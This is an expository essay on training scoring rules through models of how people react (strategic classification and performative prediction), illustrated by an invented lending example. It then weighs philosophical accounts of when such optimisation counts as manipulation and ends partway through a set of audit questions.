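# When optimizing a system through a model of human response counts as manipulation

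## How a system is optimized through predicted human reactions

Lenders, universities, employers and online platforms use statistical rules to score people, and the scores help decide who gets a loan, a place, an interview or an audience. People who learn something about such a rule often change their behavior in response. For example, a loan applicant might pay down a credit card, or a student might retake a test. Machine learning theory long assumed a fixed population that produced the same data whatever rule was applied to it. Over the past fifteen years or so, researchers have worked out how to include people's reactions in the training process, so that the resulting rule is selected partly for what it gets people to do.

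Optimizing a system through predicted human reactions is sometimes ordinary incentive design. A lender might give points for saving because savers repay, and expect the points to get more people to save. This is roughly what an employer does with a bonus. In other cases, the designer profits from people's errors, weaknesses or lack of alternatives, and others may describe this as exploitation or manipulation. The same mathematics can describe both cases, so it helps to understand the mathematics before arguing about which word applies.

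The *designer* is the person or organisation that chooses the scoring rule and the objective it serves. The *scored people* are those whose features the system uses and whose outcomes depend on the score. A *response model* is a function that predicts how scored people will change their features or behaviour under a given rule.

### The designer moves first

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) motivates the standard model with an example from school admissions. A child's success at school correlates strongly with the number of books in the parents' home, so an admissions office could use that number to help select students. But if parents found out, they could cheaply buy books they never read before applying, and the number would become less useful. This kind of response, which raises the score without changing the real quality, is called gaming.

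Hardt and colleagues think secrecy, the usual defence, is weak because information leaks, outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions, and regulations in some areas require openness. So they ask what rule a designer should publish, given that everybody will read it and act on it.

That makes the situation what economists call a Stackelberg game, in which one player (the leader) commits to a move and the other (the follower) sees it and picks the reply that suits them best. If the leader can work out the reply to each of her possible moves, she can choose the move that leads to the reply she likes most. Here the designer is the leader, whose move is to publish a rule, and the people being scored are the followers.

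Write x for a person's features and f for the rule, which returns +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Changing one's features from x to x′ has a cost, c(x, x′), which both sides know. The person's *best response* is the change that gives the most benefit net of its cost:

b(x) = the x′ that maximises f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Going from −1 to +1 is worth 2, so a rejected person finds the lowest-cost set of features that the rule would accept and moves there if the cost is below 2. Everyone else, including anyone the rule already accepts, stays put. The designer wants the rule that, after people have moved, correctly classifies as many of them as possible according to what they were before they moved. The earlier state is what counts because changing the features, for example by filling an attic with books, doesn't change the child.

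That last assumption is questionable. In the original model, nothing people do in response to the rule can change the truth about them, so every response is gaming by definition. This suits spam filters, which Hardt and colleagues used in their experiments. It suits lending much less well, because an applicant who saves more to get a loan may actually become more likely to repay it.

In the simplest case, a designer who can predict how people will react to a rule moves its cutoff. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2021) gives a small example with a single feature, on which unqualified applicants sit at −0.1 and qualified ones at 0.1. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant and rejection −1, and each unit of distance an applicant moves subtracts 1. If the cutoff is 0, unqualified applicants move across it and everyone is accepted. If the cutoff is 2, qualified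 applicants lose 1.9 by moving to it, slightly less than the 2 they gain by being accepted rather than rejected, while unqualified applicants would lose 2.1 and so stay where they are. The rule now classifies everyone correctly, but qualified applicants end up with −0.9, barely better than the −1 of those it rejects. The designer's objective counts only accuracy, so it ignores this loss.

### One applicant, two ways to gain a point

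An invented example will make the rest easier to follow. A lender scores applicants like this:

score = weight1 × savings + weight2 × a cosmetic account feature

One unit of savings costs an applicant $100 and makes repayment more likely, while one unit of the cosmetic feature costs $40 and doesn't affect repayment. The feature may correlate with repayment in the lender's data because careful customers happened to have it in the past. It plays the same role as the extra credit lines in an example from *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021), where a bank counts open credit lines and its customers open more of them to get a loan.

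Suppose an applicant is one point short of the approval score, and approval is worth more than $200 to her. Both features are measured from her current levels, so the gap is one point whatever the weights. If each feature has a weight of 0.5, she needs two more units of either one. Two units of savings cost $200, and two units of the cosmetic feature cost $80. She buys the cosmetic feature and the lender approves her, but her likelihood of repaying hasn't changed.

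Her choice depends on the weights. Gaining a point costs her 100/weight1 dollars through savings and 40/weight2 dollars through the cosmetic feature. Suppose the lender keeps weight1 at 0.5, so that a point through savings costs $200, and lowers weight2. When weight2 is 0.4, she needs 2.5 cosmetic units, which cost $100. At 0.25 she needs four, which cost $160. At 0.2 she needs five, which cost $200, so she is indifferent between the two routes. Below 0.2 she saves, because saving is cheaper.

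So the best response depends on both the person and the rule. We write it as b(x, θ), where θ stands for the numbers that define the rule (here, the two weights).

### Data that depend on the rule

Strategic classification assumes that people calculate their best response to a rule. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption and lets the whole distribution of the data depend on the rule. D(θ) is the distribution of people and outcomes observed once rule θ is in use. The designer tries to minimize the rule's average loss, a measure of how badly it does, on the distribution that the rule itself brings about. Strategic classification is the special case in which D(θ) comes from moving everyone in the original population to their best response. The general framework also covers cases where nobody is strategic. For example, if a bank charges a customer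 a higher interest rate because it predicts that they may default, the higher rate makes default more likely, whatever the customer thinks of the bank's model.

A coin-flip example from Perdomo and colleagues shows that an overconfident forecast can have a lower error than one that matches how often the outcome happens. There are two kinds of people, and each forecast shifts the outcome slightly in its own direction. As an illustration, suppose that for one kind the outcome would happen 70% of the time if forecasts had no effect, and that a forecast above 50% raises that rate by a fifth of its excess over 50 points. A forecaster who keeps retraining on fresh data settles at a forecast of 75%, and the outcome then happens 75% of the time. The lowest squared error, however, comes from forecasting about 83%, even though the outcome then happens only about 77% of the time. The higher forecast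 makes the outcome more lopsided, and lopsided outcomes are easier to forecast.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field under the same main title, have names for what is going on. A designer who replaces an old rule with a new one can lower her loss in two ways:

new loss = (loss of the new rule on today's population) + (change in that loss once the population has shifted)

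Doing well on the first part is called *learning*, and doing well on the second *steering*, which means moving people to where the objective is easier to satisfy. How much the designer can gain from steering depends on her *performative power*, which is how far she can change people's behaviour by changing the algorithm, and if she has none she can only learn.

The forecaster's only goal in the coin example is accuracy. Steering follows mathematically as soon as the designer minimises the loss that her own rule brings about, so I would not read anything sinister into the word at this stage.

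### Passing gradients through people

Modern systems learn by gradient descent. The computer works out, for each number in θ, which way a small nudge would lower the loss, makes the nudges, and repeats this many times. To train against people's reactions, then, the designer needs the gradient of a loss that has the reactions inside it:

L(θ) = E[ l(θ, b(x, θ), y) ]

Here l is the loss on one person, y is that person's true outcome (repaid or defaulted, say), and E takes the average over the population. Notice that θ comes in twice. It determines how the rule scores whatever features it sees, and it also determines which features people show up with. The chain rule of calculus gives each role its own term:

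dL/dθ = E[ ∂l/∂θ + (∂l/∂b) × (∂b/∂θ) ]

The first piece is the *direct term*, which holds people's current features fixed and gives the change in the rule that would score them better. The second is the *response term*, which multiplies how much people's behaviour shifts when the rule changes by how much the designer gains or loses from that shift. In the lender example, the applicant buys 1/weight2 units of the cosmetic feature. When weight2 is 0.5, the derivative of this amount is −4, so if the lender lowers the weight by 0.01, she buys about 0.04 units more. The other factor measures how much the lender gains or loses from that increase.

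The split goes back at least to Izzo and colleagues. To estimate the response term, their algorithm has the designer deploy a series of slightly different rules and infer the slope from how the data change. This requires an assumption about the general shape of the data, but no theory of why people react. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that ordinary retraining follows only the first term, which is why the retraining forecaster ended up at 75% and missed the better score at 83%.

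The other way to get the response term is to write down a response model and differentiate it, but hard thresholds make the derivative uninformative. A lender denies applicants below a cutoff and approves those above it, so the derivative of the decision is zero everywhere except at the cutoff, where it is undefined. People's best responses jump in the same way. The applicant above changes only the cosmetic feature at every weight2 from 0.5 down to just over 0.2, then switches entirely to savings. If a lender wants her to save and differentiates her response at a weight2 of 0.5, the derivative of her savings is zero. This is correct for small changes in weight2, but it doesn't indicate which way to adjust weight2 during training.

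In 2021, Levanon and Rosenfeld introduced the now-standard solution, which replaces the hard step with a smooth S-shaped curve. A setting called the temperature controls the curve's steepness, and lowering it brings the curve closer to the original step. With a smooth curve, a person's best response changes gradually as the rule changes. Finding that response is still an optimisation problem, so they solve a series of simpler approximations and pass the last one to a solver whose answer can be differentiated. The procedure becomes a neural network layer that takes in features and outputs predicted reactions, and training passes gradients back through those reactions.

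Training a rule on predicted responses works, at least against simulated people. In the first test, on social-network accounts, some of which belonged to spammers, a rule trained without regard to reactions was right 81% of the time when nobody reacted. Once the accounts could respond, it was right about 54% of the time, on data where guessing gets 50%. A rule trained using the predicted responses was right about 80% of the time when accounts responded. However, the responses were simulated with the same kind of formula used in training, so the result is little evidence of how well the rule would work if people behaved differently.

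Smoothing can make the predicted reactions wrong. The crudest version removes the step at the cutoff and has people seek a higher raw score, which removes *Strategic Classification*'s limit on the cost a person would rationally bear. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) reports that the simulated people sometimes incur a cost greater than acceptance is worth to them. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2026) shows that in the simplest case, a linear rule with a cost that grows as the square of the distance moved, the smoothed model moves everybody by the same amount in the same direction, however far they are from the cutoff. As a result, some people move farther than they need to, and others who could have crossed the cutoff stop short of it.

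The alternative keeps the hard cutoff as a constraint and looks for the change that gets the person accepted with the least effort, provided acceptance is worth more than that effort. The implicit function theorem then gives the derivative of the solution with respect to θ. On Give Me Some Credit, a public set of borrower records, the crude response model predicted that 3.8% of people would change their classification under a linear rule, while the constrained model predicted 24.9%, so a designer using the crude model would think the problem was small.

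Geary and colleagues also ran probably the cleanest test of how much the response term matters. They trained networks twice with the same response model, once with both terms of the gradient and once with only the direct term, and measured accuracy after simulated people had reacted. On the borrower records, the response term raised accuracy from 60.8% to 64.2%. (A rule that ignored reactions entirely got 61.2%, so predicting the reactions without using their slope did not help.) On bank-customer data, it raised accuracy from 81.3% to 85.5%. The response term helped on seven of nine data sets, on some of them by less than the margin of error, and on one of the other two it lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 64.5%. Given these results, the paper's description of the benefit as consistent is too strong.

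### How much the response model knows about people

This kind of optimization depends on the response model, and there is little evidence to support such models. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no data set that records how a real population's features changed under a range of deployed rules. Collecting one would be slow, expensive and possibly unethical. A bank, for example, would have to deploy many lending rules and wait, perhaps for years, to see how applicants responded to each. Researchers instead take real records and add reactions generated by a formula.

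The formula usually assumes that people know the rule exactly and respond to it perfectly. Kehrenberg and colleagues call this unrealistic for most settings, since institutions tend to keep their models private and people see only the decisions. *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2022) loosens the assumption by having people maximise the benefit they *believe* they will get, which may differ from what they do get. With this change, a designer can optimise against people's misunderstandings as easily as against their interests.

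Another worry about assuming perfect rationality concerns the people being scored more than the designer. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that, compared with a broad class of other assumptions about behaviour, the standard rational-agent assumption leads to optimal rules with the highest *social burden*, the cost that deserving people must bear to be classified correctly. The cutoff at 2 in the earlier example illustrates this. If the designer believes that unqualified people will spend up to the full value of acceptance, she sets the cutoff so high that only qualified people can just manage to reach it. If her belief is wrong, qualified people bear that cost unnecessarily.

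### The same term in two lenders

The response term does not by itself prove bad intent, so an auditor cannot establish intent just by checking the training code for a gradient that runs through a model of human behaviour.

Designers who are trying to help people also train systems through predicted responses. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) gives a training method for rules meant to encourage real change. The method simulates how people will respond to the current weights, estimates how those responses would alter their true outcomes, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent on the result. Levanon and Rosenfeld's 2022 paper studies recommendation systems where the users and the designer both want accurate predictions, and the designer also trains through the users' predicted responses. Their earlier paper adds the users' welfare to the objective,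 and the gradient for that term passes through the same response layer.

Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in their review *When Predictions Shape Reality*, note that firms with high performative power can steer people towards outcomes that are more profitable for the firm. They also describe two opposed attitudes to predictions that change behaviour, and endorse neither. One sees the effect as potentially good, and the other seeks to counteract it. They cite the philosopher Khosrowi's view that both are inadequate, because the first may let values distort a model until it should not be trusted, and the second may give up real benefits.

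The example of the invented lender shows how close the two cases can get. The lender again starts with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and uses a smooth response model, in which a growing share of applicants turn to saving as the cosmetic route becomes more expensive. If this lender wants applicants to save because savers repay, the response term points toward a lower weight2.

A second lender earns a commission on every unit of the cosmetic feature. As weight2 falls, each applicant who sticks with the cosmetic route must buy more units to make up her missing point. So when weight2 is 0.5, this lender's response term also pushes it down, as long as few applicants have switched to saving. The two lenders have the same response model, the same applicant, and response terms with the same sign.

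The two lenders differ only around 0.2. The first continues past 0.2, and the applicant puts $200 into savings. The second stops just above 0.2, where the applicant, responding exactly as described earlier, spends nearly $200 on almost five units of something useless.

An auditor who finds the response term in either lender's code learns that the lender took people's reactions into account. A rule that blocked the term would stop both lenders. The auditor would need to know more before calling either one a manipulator.

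## Choosing a definition of manipulation to judge by

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and the definition an auditor uses affects what else they would need to know about the two lenders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) separates the question of which influences are manipulative (identification) from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong (evaluation). Robert Noggle, who wrote the entry, defends one of the competing definitions, so he is not neutral when he objects to the others. But most of his objections are counterexamples, which readers can test against their own use of the word.

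How someone defines manipulation limits what they can say about whether it is always wrong, and vice versa. Suppose someone defines manipulation as every influence other than rational argument and coercion, and also holds that manipulation is always wrong. Then a shop that cuts its prices to attract customers does wrong. Almost nobody would accept this, so anyone who holds both claims has to give one up. The philosopher Allen Wood argues against defining manipulation as wrongful influence, because he wants the word to pick out facts that could then give people a reason to condemn something. An auditor should avoid that definition too, because it would require her to settle whether a scoring rule is wrong before she could report that it manipulates anyone.

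We can test the definitions on the lender that wants applicants to save, supposing that it acts openly. It leaves the cosmetic feature's weight at 0.5, raises the weight on savings from 0.5 to 2, and publishes both weights and its reason, that savers repay. The applicant who is one point short can now close the gap by saving $50 instead of $200, while the cosmetic route still costs $80. She saves the $50 and gets the loan. The lender's response model predicted that she would, and the lender chose the weight because of that prediction.

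### Hidden influence

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum give an especially influential definition, written with online systems in mind: "manipulation is hidden influence". An influence is hidden if people are not consciously aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. The three philosophers had argued in *Online Manipulation* (2018) that such influence covertly subverts a person's power to decide, and that information technology makes it much easier to exert.

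The hidden-influence definition does best with influences that work through quirks of attention and judgement. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes a doctor whose 90-year-old patient insists on an expensive treatment that he thinks is futile. He tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90% do, because he knows how people react to the two wordings. She decides against it. It seems right to say that he manipulated her, even though he told no lie and she thought about her decision. The definition explains why, because she does not know that the wording influenced her.

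Nagging is a counterexample to the idea that manipulation must be hidden. When a teenager asks for a new phone forty times, his parents will almost certainly notice the influence, yet people ordinarily call this manipulative. The same is true of guilt trips and peer pressure. Some philosophers have responded that manipulators hide their intentions, not necessarily their influence. Radim Bělohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions other than their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield that they use methods that make their intentions deniable. But the teenager's intention to get the phone is as obvious as his method.

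Manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. If it did, a designer could keep any scoring rule from counting as manipulative by publishing it. A lender could announce that it sends loan offers on the days when its model predicts that a customer will be too worn down to refuse, and some customers would still be too worn down to refuse.

### Trickery

In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Noggle compares manipulating someone to adjusting three psychological levers, belief, desire and emotion, each of which has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones relevant to the matter at hand. Desires should conform to what a person believes she has most reason to do. Emotions should fit the situation and make things stand out to the degree that they matter. Someone acts manipulatively when he tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions "fall short of these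 ideals".

This account covers much more than lying. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit over the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be planning layoffs. The layoffs are a real possibility and her worry is reasonable, but they have nothing to do with the holidays. Jack mentions them because Jill is easier to bully when she is anxious. Anne Barnhill's 2014 version adds that the shortfall is typically not in the target's interest. Claudia Mills proposed a similar account in 1995, in which the manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones.

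The trickery account is attractive partly because it does not condemn techniques as such. Someone who describes a famine vividly, so that a listener will give it the weight it deserves, uses the same technique as a demagogue who stirs up a baseless fear. They differ in whether they move the listener toward or away from a warranted response. This suits the present subject, since two lenders with the same response model can use it to move borrowers in different directions.

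Philosophers disagree about who sets the ideals. In 1996 Noggle chose the influencer's own view of them because this makes manipulation parallel to lying, which depends on what the liar believes, and guarantees that at least one person can know whether manipulation has taken place. He accepted that, on this view, a sincere racist who spreads fear does not manipulate, however badly he behaves otherwise. Others, such as Jason Hanna, prefer an objective standard. With a scoring rule, the choice of standard can change the verdict. Suppose a bank honestly but wrongly believes that open credit lines are a sign of reliability, and therefore advises its customers to open more of them. The bank has not manipulated anyone by the influencer's standard, but it may have by an objective one. The influencer's standard is a poor one for an auditor because, as Noggle himself concluded, outsiders can seldom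 tell whether a stranger is acting manipulatively, and people would mostly have to police themselves by conscience.

Pressure is a bigger problem for the trickery account. If a friend sincerely threatens to end the friendship unless he gets his way, the person who gives in may have an accurate belief about the threat and an appropriate amount of dread. Noggle tried to explain sulking as trickery, arguing that a sulker makes his wishes seem more important than they are. That works for a quarrel about where to have dinner, but it does not obviously work when refusing would have real consequences and the target has judged them correctly.

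### Pressure short of coercion

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), one of the earliest sustained philosophical treatments of manipulation, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King treat manipulation mainly as a form of pressure. They describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not persuaded that the drug is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. He could refuse, though he would find it "awkward and difficult". Faden and her colleagues count cases like this, which fall between rational persuasion and coercion, as manipulation. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver later proposed a boundary between manipulation and coercion, under which an incentive becomes coercive when nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to turn it down.

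The pressure account covers nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, but it misses pure misdirection, which involves no pressure. Most of its defenders accept this and claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate. Its lower boundary is a bigger problem for anyone who designs incentives. Discounts and salaries are neither arguments nor threats, so if everything between argument and threat counts as manipulation, both are manipulative.

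Joel Rudinow had suggested a narrower version in 1978. On his view, pressure is manipulative only if the manipulator aims it at a weakness they believe will leave the target unable to resist. His final definition counts either deception or this kind of pressure as manipulation, and several later writers have followed him. The combined definition fits the examples better than either half does alone. But it doesn't explain why people use one word for two things that work so differently, a puzzle the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises.

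### Mistakes, reasons and clusters

To solve this problem, Noggle now argues in his 2025 book that manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Pressure induces *akrasia*, or weakness of will, in which a person judges that she should do one thing but does another. For example, the teenager's parents think he should not have the phone but buy it to stop the nagging.

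This seems right about nagging. It is less clear that all manipulative pressure works through weakness of will, which the philosopher Shlomo Cohen has questioned. The patient in the doctor's office might judge, correctly, that his doctor's goodwill is worth more to him than avoiding an unnecessary pill. If so, he has made no mistake, and on Noggle's account the doctor has not manipulated him, no matter how much the doctor meant to pressure him.

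Massimo Renzo, also in 2025, describes manipulating people as "intentionally interfering with their efforts to adequately respond to their reasons for action". The manipulator wants them to fall short, either by doing something they lack good reason to do or by doing the right thing for the wrong reason. Renzo stresses that the manipulator relies on people's reasoning rather than switching it off. Gorin's example of a candidate who privately doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to religious voters illustrates this. The plan works only because the voters can infer that a man who shares their faith might be worth voting for.

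Another of Gorin's cases is harder for this approach. Jacques believes in God, and also believes that without God he would have no reason to live. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, looks for the strongest arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over carefully, accepts them and kills himself. Gorin concludes that one person can manipulate another using nothing except good reasons or sound arguments. Relative to his own beliefs and values, Jacques responded to his reasons perfectly well. To say that he fell short, one has to bring in reasons that he did not recognise, such as a reason to go on living whatever the truth about God. So Renzo's definition needs a ruling on which reasons count, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as the main unfinished business of all such accounts. (The case is awkward for the trickery account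 too. If James believes his own arguments, he has given Jacques a belief that he takes to be true and relevant.)

In *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, Cohen (2025) argues that there is no definition of manipulation to find, because it is a cluster concept with no feature or set of features that is both necessary and sufficient. The metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism holds the cluster together. It fits an influence better the more of these features the influence has: an intention to influence people in this mechanical way, getting inside the target's head, exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, lack of transparency, effects that the target does not want, and departure from what people expect in the situation. Many of these features come in degrees, and so does manipulation.

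The cluster view explains why each neat definition runs into exceptions, but it gives no cutoff to someone who has to approve or reject a scoring rule. In 2022, Barnhill argued that for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature that provoked the charge of manipulation and asking whether influence with that feature is a problem. The theoretical dispute continues. *Manipulation*, an editorial by De Marco and Davies for the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, introduces an exchange between Noggle and Cohen and announces comments by four more philosophers for March 2027.

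### Changing the situation or changing the mind

All of these accounts focus on what happens in the target's mind. An incentive seems to work differently, because it changes what the person's options are worth. There is a separate disagreement about whether this kind of influence can be manipulation at all, and it may be the most important one for scoring rules.

The standard example is Rudinow's. A man named Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him, and the admitting officer refuses because the clinic is overburdened. Smith says he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that she will have to take him. Half an hour later the police bring him back, believing he is a suicide risk, and she admits him. Smith deceived the police, but the admitting officer knew what he was doing, and he left her no workable alternative. Rudinow thought it beyond question that Smith had manipulated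 both. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, calls what Smith did to the police psychological manipulation and what he did to the officer situational manipulation.

The political scientist William Riker wrote a book about situational manipulation, which he described as "structuring the world so you can win". His cases include redrawn electoral districts and carefully ordered votes. Many philosophers don't count this as manipulation. Joseph Raz held that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with people's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Mills used the word only for morally problematic changes to the internal side of a choice. In 1996 Noggle said Rudinow's cases were better described as maneuvering, and compared the difference to that between herding cattle and riding a horse.

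The lender herds applicants by changing what a unit of savings is worth and leaving them to decide how to respond. On Raz's, Mills's and Noggle's views, the savings incentive considered by itself is not manipulation, so the lender needs no further defence against that charge. On Riker's view it is manipulation, or at least close to it, since most of his own cases change the outcome without changing anybody's decision. Whitfield's view falls in between, because he counts altering people's incentives as a central type of manipulation, but only where the method makes the manipulator's intentions deniable, and this lender has published its intentions.

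Noggle also compares psychological manipulation to a trick and situational manipulation to a trap. A trap closes options that were open before, while a trick leaves all the options in place and gets the person to pick a particular one. When the lender raises the weight on savings, one route to a loan becomes cheaper and the cost of the other stays the same, so the applicant's cheapest route falls from $80 to $50. If the lender had instead got her to save by lowering the cosmetic weight, her cheapest route would have risen from $80 to $200. Her behaviour would look much the same in the data in both cases, but only lowering the cosmetic weight resembles a trap. Even that may be fair, because the cosmetic feature doesn't help the lender predict repayment.

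A designer can't show that incentives aren't manipulation just by calling them situational, because the boundary between changing a person's situation and interfering with their mind is too blurred. Someone who threatens to end a friendship changes the objective situation, because one option no longer comes with the friendship, but this still seems as direct an interference with a person's mind as most lies. Shakespeare's Iago only has a handkerchief moved, but he does it to make Othello believe that his wife is unfaithful. Published weights can work the same way if people misunderstand them.

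Another defence would be that the rule needs some weights and no choice of weights is neutral. Riker argued along these lines about the chairman of an aviation club who arranged a series of votes to get the airplanes he wanted. Every order of voting would have favoured somebody, so Riker saw no reason why the chairman should act against his own interests. Noggle answers that even if there is no uniquely correct way to draw electoral districts, it does not follow that all ways are equally legitimate, and the same reply works for weights.

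### One lender under each account

The table gives each account's verdict on the lender that openly raises the weight on savings, assuming that the applicant understands the rule and nothing else about her situation is unusual.

| Account | Is it manipulation? | Why | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | She knows the weights and the purpose behind them | Weights or a purpose that she could not easily discover |
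| Trickery | No | Her beliefs about the rule are true, and her wish to save fits them | Wording that suggests saving guarantees approval |
| Pressure short of coercion | Yes on the broadest version, no on Rudinow's | The loan pulls on her without being an argument, but the pull targets no weakness | Offers aimed at people who cannot resist them |
| Induced mistake | No | Spending $50 rather than $80 is no error and takes no weakness of will | Gains that depend on people misjudging the rule |
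| Reasoning turned against reasons | No | The lender gives her a reason to save, and she responds to it | A design meant to distract her from stronger reasons |
| Cluster of features | Hardly at all | The lender plans around her predicted response, but openly and much as people expect of lenders | Secrecy, vulnerable targets, unwanted effects |
| Situational manipulation | Yes, if the term covers any arranged incentive | The lender set things up so that her best choice is the one it wants | A definition limited to changes of mind |

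The savings incentive is manipulation only under the broadest definitions, which would also make an employer's bonus manipulation. This is a reason to prefer a narrower definition, if calling something manipulation is meant to criticise it.

The lender that earns a commission on the cosmetic feature is harder to classify as manipulative under the narrower accounts. Suppose it keeps the weights it settled on earlier but publishes everything, including the commission. The applicant still spends nearly $200 on the cosmetic feature, now knowing that it is useless. Nothing is hidden from her, she has no false beliefs, and she has made no mistake, since buying the feature is her cheapest way to get a loan. On most of the definitions, this lender has not manipulated her. It has profited from its control over something she needs, which is more naturally called exploitation. An auditor who checked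 only for manipulation would not flag it. In practice, such a lender would probably let customers believe that the feature made them better borrowers, and then the trickery and mistake accounts would apply.

### What makes manipulation wrong

Few philosophers think that manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. The usual counterexample is an interrogator who plays on a captured terrorist's emotions to find out where she has hidden a bomb. A weaker position is that manipulation is always *pro tanto* wrong, which means it always counts against an act but can be outweighed by other considerations. On this view, the interrogator did the right thing but should have preferred an honest method if one had been available. A still weaker position is that there is only a presumption against manipulation, which some settings cancel completely. For example, a footballer who tricks the goalkeeper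 into diving the wrong way does nothing even *pro tanto* wrong. Marcia Baron combines the two positions, arguing that the presumption is sometimes cancelled and that, where it applies, the wrong can still be outweighed.

Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is even typically bad. *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* argues that no wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. It also argues that manipulation is a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand each other where rational persuasion would fail or backfire. The disagreement is partly about words, because Cohen counts many harmless acts as manipulation, such as soothing an insecure person by non-rational means so that a conversation can start. His argument also draws on dealings between people who know each other. It offers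 much less support for manipulation by a lender that deals with thousands of strangers, where a presumption against manipulation still looks reasonable.

Harm is the most obvious reason manipulation can be wrong, but it cannot be the only one, because some manipulation helps its target. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is wavering, and a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. The friend has done her good, but many people would still wish he had found a more honest way.

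A second explanation is that manipulation undermines autonomy, the ability to run one's own life by one's own decisions. Susser and colleagues hold this view of hidden influence. In an influential 2005 objection, Sarah Buss argued that manipulators usually leave the choice to the target, and even count on her to make it, so they do not take away her autonomy. Nor would an autonomous person necessarily refuse such influence. Courtship involves a good deal of it, and few people would give up romantic love to avoid it. *Autonomy and online manipulation* likewise maintains that a person can be manipulated while fully autonomous, and that the claim that online manipulation deprives people of autonomy needs empirical evidence. Defenders of the autonomy explanation can answer that false beliefs make a person worse at reaching her own goals, even if she chooses every step herself, and that this is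 a loss of autonomy in one good sense of the word. This answer seems sound for a scoring rule that misleads people, but it does not apply to one they understand.

A third explanation starts from Cohen's metaphor. Mills wrote that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", so a bad reason is as useful to him as a good one if it works. This echoes Kant's principle that people should not treat one another merely as means. In Renzo's version, the manipulator takes over the target's capacity to act for reasons and uses it for his own ends.

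Mills's description should make any designer who trains through a response model uncomfortable, because the response term contains no information about why people's behaviour shifts. If applicants would respond equally to a real benefit and to a misleading label, the gradient is the same for both. In this sense every designer who uses the method treats reasons as causal levers, including the lender with the savings incentive. That lender's defence is that it checked which kind of influence it was using. Michael Klenk, who sees manipulation as a kind of carelessness about whether an influence reveals reasons to people, would probably consider that check decisive.

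Noggle argues from his latest definition that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. This explanation is simple but may be incomplete, since people who discover that someone has manipulated them often feel violated, which is more than they feel about an ordinary error. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons why manipulation is bad. The Kantian reason is that it deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. The welfare reason is that people usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do, so an outsider who displaces their choices will often choose worse. The welfare reason applies even to the best-intentioned lender, which knows that savers repay but does not know what else the applicant needed the $50 for.

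Sophie Gibert denies that any of these explanations is needed. In a 2023 paper she argues that when manipulation is wrong, the wrong is "nothing over and above the wrong of infringing other rights". She supports this with cases of manipulation that seem to wrong nobody. *Manipulation in Work and Play* replies that her cases come from legal advocacy, negotiation and games, where people dispute the morality of such tactics, so her intuitions about them are weak evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that she must identify an infringed right in every clear case of wrongful manipulation, and that there should be independent reason to believe in that right. Her view is still useful to an auditor because it directs attention to specific claims that an applicant might have, such as a claim to truthful terms. These are much easier to investigate than whether someone treated the applicant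 as a mechanism. An auditor using this view could also find the lender with the commission at fault, provided that charging people for useless things as a condition of credit infringes one of their rights.

### Four questions to ask of a scoring rule

The idea of an induced mistake is probably the best single guide for judging a scoring rule. It covers false beliefs, misleading wording and giving in against one's better judgement, and it excludes ordinary incentives. It also applies to a rule whose effects nobody planned, as long as mistakes are judged by the facts and the person's own aims rather than by what the designer believed. But the example of the lender with the commission shows that it misses some bad designs, and Barnhill's advice to look at particular features suits an audit better than a single verdict does. The accounts suggest four questions.

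One test is whether the influence is hidden, meaning that the people affected could not easily find out what the rule rewards and why. Publishing the rule may not be enough. The political theorist Andrew Sabl has described how politicians disguise procedural maneuvers by releasing far more information than outsiders can digest, and a lender that published four hundred weights with no explanation would do much the same. Hidden influence deserves suspicion, but influence that people can discover could still fail other tests.

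One test for manipulation is whether the influence works through error, meaning that the applicant would not buy the cosmetic feature if she knew it had no bearing on repayment. In the original example she would still buy it, because it is the cheapest way to get approved. Another applicant might buy it because she believes it will make her a safer borrower, and stop once somebody corrects her. Their purchases look the same in the lender's records, so an auditor cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an applicant is acting on a mistake.

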